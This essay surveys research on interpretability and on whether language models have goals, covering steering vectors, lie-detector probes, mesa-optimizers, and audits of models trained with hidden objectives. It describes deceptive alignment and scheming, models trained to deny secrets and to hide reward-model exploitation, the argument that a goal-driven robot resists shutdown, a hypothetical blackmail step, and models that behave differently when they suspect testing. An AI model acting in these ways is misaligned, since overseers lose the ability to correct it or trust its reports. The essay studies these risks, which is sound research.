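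Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else this second method changes. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% without steering to 4.4% at the highest strength. Hallucination fell less, from above 96% to 77.3%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so the usual checks would not have revealed the effect on safety. The training data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have mainly prevented that.

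In this case the side effect was welcome. With the sycophancy vector, Llama-3.1-8B became slightly more vulnerable on one safety benchmark (from 8.2% to 11.9%) and slightly less vulnerable on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise, but the large shifts appeared in all three models.

A vector's name can also be too broad. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the text used to compute the "evil" vector by the kind of evil it expressed. Few examples showed harm done from wounded pride or for a moral cause, so the vector may represent those kinds poorly.

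Evidence on transfer to new situations is mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a vector had a strong effect on some inputs and no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Small changes in wording often weakened the effect. By contrast, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction for confidence built only from maths problems also shifted the confidence three models expressed on general-knowledge questions.

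In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, each of which defines a direction, on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked on others, such as logic or facts about fictional worlds. But the probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the user expected falsehoods. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist, but training on one kind of truth doesn't reliably find it.

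That general direction did not work for steering. In a smaller Llama model, it slightly reduced the preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while most of the narrower directions slightly increased it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together.

### What does an "honesty" direction track?

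Fodor's disjunction problem has a practical counterpart here. Zou's procedure places the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement obeys the first instruction and disobeys the second, so the resulting direction could just as well track obedience as honesty. It could also track the instruction itself, regardless of what the model then says. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions that a direction built from true and false statements could instead track how commonly people hold a belief.

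Researchers can separate these readings by testing cases where they conflict. To find out whether a direction tracks the instruction, they can instruct the model to deceive but have it give a reply that asserts nothing, so that there is no lie to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) ran this test on probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, and the probes still distinguished them. A high score from such a probe is therefore not enough to show that it detects lies.

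von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three more tests and ran them on eight earlier probes, including Zou's. In each test, the false answer has something else in its favour:

- **Obedience.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.
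- **Likelihood.** Earlier questions in the conversation have wrong answers because a scoring rule rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test | Zou's direction | New probe by von Klinski and colleagues |
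|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0.069 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Zou's direction almost always ranked obedient falsehoods as more honest than disobedient truths. It wasn't following the character's beliefs, though, and a probe that tracked only obedience would have had no basis for the direction's perfect score on that test. The direction seems to mix obedience with something closer to truth.

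None of these tests directly checks whether truth directions only track what people accept, but two results give some evidence against that idea. TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, and Zou's truthfulness direction still did much better on them than the models' own answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they rejected is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth.

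The new probe did better because von Klinski's team included training examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, so the true answer differed from the obedient one. This is a good answer to the practical side of the disjunction problem, since researchers can rule out an alternative interpretation of what a probe detects once they have thought of it.

Researchers may not think of every rival explanation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) developed a probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers the title's question about its previous message. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the probe passed all three of von Klinski's tests almost perfectly. But its score fell to 0.171 when the true and false answers both followed a prompt that made the model play a character such as a flat-earther, so something other than the three known rivals was misleading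 it.

### Does the probe show what the model believes?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will help auditors as one tool among many, even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. If a direction has no definite content, it could still be useful for auditing and steering, because both need only a reliable effect. It couldn't fulfill the strong hope, because whether a high score shows that a model is honest depends on what the score means.

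Their own results fit this division. They trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. Their two probes had median accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on lies that a prompt had asked for, and 0.52 and 0.65 on the secretive models, where guessing scores 0.5 in both cases.

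In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on models of this type with larger probes and about 153,000 training conversations. On five of eight secretive models, their probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. However, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" worked about as well. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probes.

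One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials, but only 2% of the same model's denials to users of the free service, whom it treats normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. That is plausible, but the probe could also have missed lies. Only independent evidence of the model's beliefs could settle the question, and Cooney and colleagues point out that gathering such evidence is itself a form of lie detection.

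Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why beliefs are harder to find than concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the complete proposition wouldn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, and proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes, as a long-term aim. He allows for simplified attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

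Most concept directions detect a concept without showing the model's attitude toward it, such as belief or intent. Zou and colleagues' indicator for immorality activated at the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, and they acknowledged that it may not track intent. Honesty is especially hard to detect because it depends on whether what a model asserts matches what it believes, so finding the concept of honesty, or even of truth, is not enough. Researchers face the same gap between concept and attitude when they look for goals inside models.

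Models may also use concepts that nobody thinks to look for. Zou's procedure requires a named concept, and persona vectors require a description of a trait. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can miss distinctions that a model uses but humans have no concept for. Researchers might locate one of these distinctions, measure when it is active and predict the effects of changing it without being able to say what it represents. Even if many models converged on the same distinction, that would not make it understandable to humans.

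Part of their argument is the mathematical claim that an idealised network has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This shows little by itself, because a trained network may not use any of the properties that can't be described. They accept that whether it does is an empirical question.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without a list of concepts to look for, so they depend less on human categories. They steered worse than the difference of averages in AxBench (0.165 against 0.239), though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. Someone still has to label the directions, usually with the help of another language model, and a distinction that has no human name is most likely to get a misleading label or none.

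## Do language models contain goals, and does the risk argument need them to?

A model can represent a concept such as money or power without pursuing it, so finding the concept in its activations doesn't show whether the model has goals or what they are. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a trained model could have a goal of its own.

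Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training process is an optimizer, because it searches for network weights that do well on the developers' objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a shape that works was done by a person. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, with behavior that works well because training selected it. But training could also produce a network that does its own searching, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that scores highest. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to score the options its mesa-objective.

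"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from watching the system. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap succeeds at behaving like a bottle cap. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, and behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimizer.

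### Why a mismatch would matter

Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Training favours any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training data, and several might. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors later turn blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the agent may still navigate expertly, but to a red object instead of the door. In the most worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment and others call scheming, a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal it will pursue later.

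They also give a reason to expect training to produce search in the first place. Suppose training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the range of options, and the model will face $N$ situations that each require different behaviour. Giving the model the ability to do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ bits. Training spreads the rest across all $N$ situations, so the total applied to each one is

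$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Each bit used for habits is divided $N$ ways, while a bit of search is available in full every time. An extra bit of search is therefore worth learning if it takes fewer than $N$ bits to learn, and this condition is easier to meet in more varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also say in a footnote that their real worry is a system that pushes coherently towards something unsafe, and that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

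### The case against inner goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) try to refute one argument for expecting scheming. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but only a few are ones developers would want. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which is usually false. Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that this comparison is mathematically mistaken because it counts possible behaviours without giving more weight to simpler programs.

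Goal realism is the view that goals are inner causes that explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject it and defend goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits triggered by different contexts, which people may then find it convenient to sum up as a goal. Belrose explained in the comments that their attack on goal realism is a fallback in case the counting argument still works for goals.

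Some discussions of scheming imagine a general problem-solving engine with a "goal slot", where changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. One of Belrose and Pope's arguments against this picture is that such a network would have to store knowledge relevant to goals it never pursues, and would miss the shortcuts that come from specialising. They therefore expect training to produce something less flexible. Wentworth answered that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they still ended up with distinct organs. Belrose and Pope's argument also seems weaker for AI assistants, because users give them a different goal in every conversation, so flexibility is much of what their training rewards.

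Belrose and Pope add that even a real inner objective might not govern what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets operation plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But with a moderate number of plans, the result depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to produce. With an enormous number, the planner would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical records would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score.

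The example shows that a component's label is a poor guide to a system's behaviour, but it doesn't clearly show that the inner objective is irrelevant. The planner minimises the classifier's score very effectively, and the mistake was to assume that this score measured the risk of a lawsuit. A hospital that never operates is also a dangerous failure, even if no scheming is involved.

In their last argument, they return to Fodor's disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but where most small black dots are flies, snapping at black dots would have fed it equally well. Fodor concluded that natural selection could not explain why the frog aims at flies rather than black dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise inner aim to explain. They argue that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that developers have the same task with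 models, which is much easier than instilling a precise aim.

David Mathers pointed out in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that this argument conflates whether an inner representation exists with whether its meaning is exact. A particular pattern of firing neurons could make the frog snap, and so be a real inner representation, even if nothing settles whether it means "fly" or "black dot". This seems right. The frog is a good argument against goals with perfectly exact content, but not against inner states that direct behaviour.

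Another commenter mentioned that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Evolution produced people whose behavior spread their genes in the ancestral environment, but then the environment changed. "Likely situations" covers only situations like those in training, and the worry about the red doors was about situations unlike those in training.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticises, objected that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, people buy a flight to New York because they want to go there and can represent how the ticket helps. Carlsmith accepted that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models were goal-directed only in a weak sense, but thought that a model that reasons strategically about explicit goals, as people do, would count as goal-directed by a more demanding standard. Matthew Barnett argued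 that no strong form of goal realism is necessary, since people will deliberately build AIs that robustly pursue goals, some of them unintended. Belrose replied that the essay was not meant to deny that "some AIs will be well-described as having goals". This concession leaves most of the practical question open, because a good description of what a system pursues may be reason enough to worry about it.

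### What researchers have found inside models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time, with the whole grid written out in its prompt. It made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

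When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a disposition that competes with the goal in the prompt.

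The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers used these decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned. The best accuracy for predicting the next five moves exactly was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

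The study found a rough model of the task and a short plan, but it is weaker evidence that the language model uses them. Editing the activations changed the language model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study also did not find a stored goal, because the prompt supplied the goal at every step.

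Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came closer to finding a goal in a language model. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, to write programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output seemed to encode the next step. To read this output, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was taking place. Three tokens (short chunks of text) before the code for a step began, the answer matched that step over 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing a program in another programming language, it wrote the same operation in that language up to 96% of the time. They used another language model to score the matches, with credit for partial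 ones.

The state exists before the action, causes it, and leaves the means open, much as a goal slot would, so it is more than a summary of behaviour. It is also short-lived. A model of this type can't carry an internal state forward through a long text, because each time a later token reads from an earlier one, it uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with the code so far and computes what remains to be done. As this account predicts, changing what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a step redirected the model to a different step. The text of the prompt lasts, and the model repeatedly rebuilds the inner goal from it.

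### Planting a goal and looking for it

Hubinger and colleagues were worried about goals that come from training and persist whatever the prompt. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such a goal into a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in these reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents.

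Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

The five extra flaws are the most interesting result because a collection of separate habits would not have included them. The model acted as if it combined a general aim, getting high scores from reward models, with what it had learned about what they score highly. This is good evidence of a broad disposition that draws on the model's information, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by a goal. It doesn't show that the model searches over options using a stored objective. A goal reductionist could accept the result and say that the model learned a pattern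 wider than the training examples.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many opening passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On the group of models where they were most useful, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

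Researchers planted the dispositions in these models, and nobody located a goal inside them. This doesn't show that inner goals are absent, since the tools may be poor at finding them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results on planted behaviours depend a lot on the training method and may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Can a system without drives resist being switched off?

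In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no goals of their own, for reasons close to the enactivists'. A living thing constantly rebuilds itself and dies if the process stops. Natural selection has therefore given organisms drives towards whatever keeps them alive, and quick internal tests of what is good or bad for them. Heylighen sees these tests as the origin of value. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

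A language model does nothing to maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops until people restore the supply. Heylighen calls its goals "allotelic", meaning they come from someone else. Competition for resources gave animals a desire to dominate, but people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to make them submissive. Heylighen concludes that we needn't worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate us.

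The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes an argument that doesn't depend on drives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The same is true of almost any objective, whether it came from evolution or from a user. So even if Heylighen is right about where a language model's goals come from, that doesn't make the model safe.

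Heylighen also replies to arguments of this kind that no system could work out every possible obstacle to its goal, because the number of possible sequences of events grows far too quickly. Heylighen estimates that even a chess game has around 10<sup>88</sup>. Intelligent systems therefore have to consider only the steps that seem relevant. Language models do this by choosing plausible continuations of a text, and because they learned from human writing, the continuations they rate as plausible reflect human values. In Heylighen's view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never generate the option of using people as raw material.

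That may well be true of paperclips, but a system doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice a fairly obvious one, such as an off switch. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. Human writing doesn't make resistance implausible either, since it is full of people who refuse to be stopped and stories about machines that do the same. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and relies on safety training to prevent it. Heylighen therefore concedes that a goal borrowed from the user can lead to harmful steps without any drive behind it.

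Russell's argument also applies only to a system that understands it could be switched off, can act to prevent this, and chooses actions for their effect on a later outcome. A sub-goal that lasts for one line of code gives a model little reason to protect itself. The argument applies better to an agent that works on a project for days and keeps rereading its instructions.

### If goals are only patterns of behaviour

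Even if Belrose and Pope are right that talk of a model's goals only sums up its habits, we can still describe the agent in the maze. It went to red doors in training, and we can ask whether it will go to blue doors or to other red objects when it has to choose between them. We can also describe scheming as a pattern of behaving well under observation and differently elsewhere. Belrose and Pope themselves list, among the major open questions, how a model's patterns extend to unfamiliar situations.

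Inner goals would make a difference in situations that training never covered. A system that searches for ways to achieve an objective can still pursue it competently there, while a bundle of habits seems more likely to fail clumsily and inconsistently. If models are bundles of habits, sustained plots against their developers are less likely, but how much less depends on how general the habits are. The behavior of the model that exploited flaws it had only read about suggests that they can be quite general.

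There is some encouraging evidence that wrongly learned goals can be corrected. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this.

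That solution worked because the researchers knew which two patterns to separate and could easily create examples that separated them. It is much harder to give a model examples of situations in which nobody is training or testing it. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside them.
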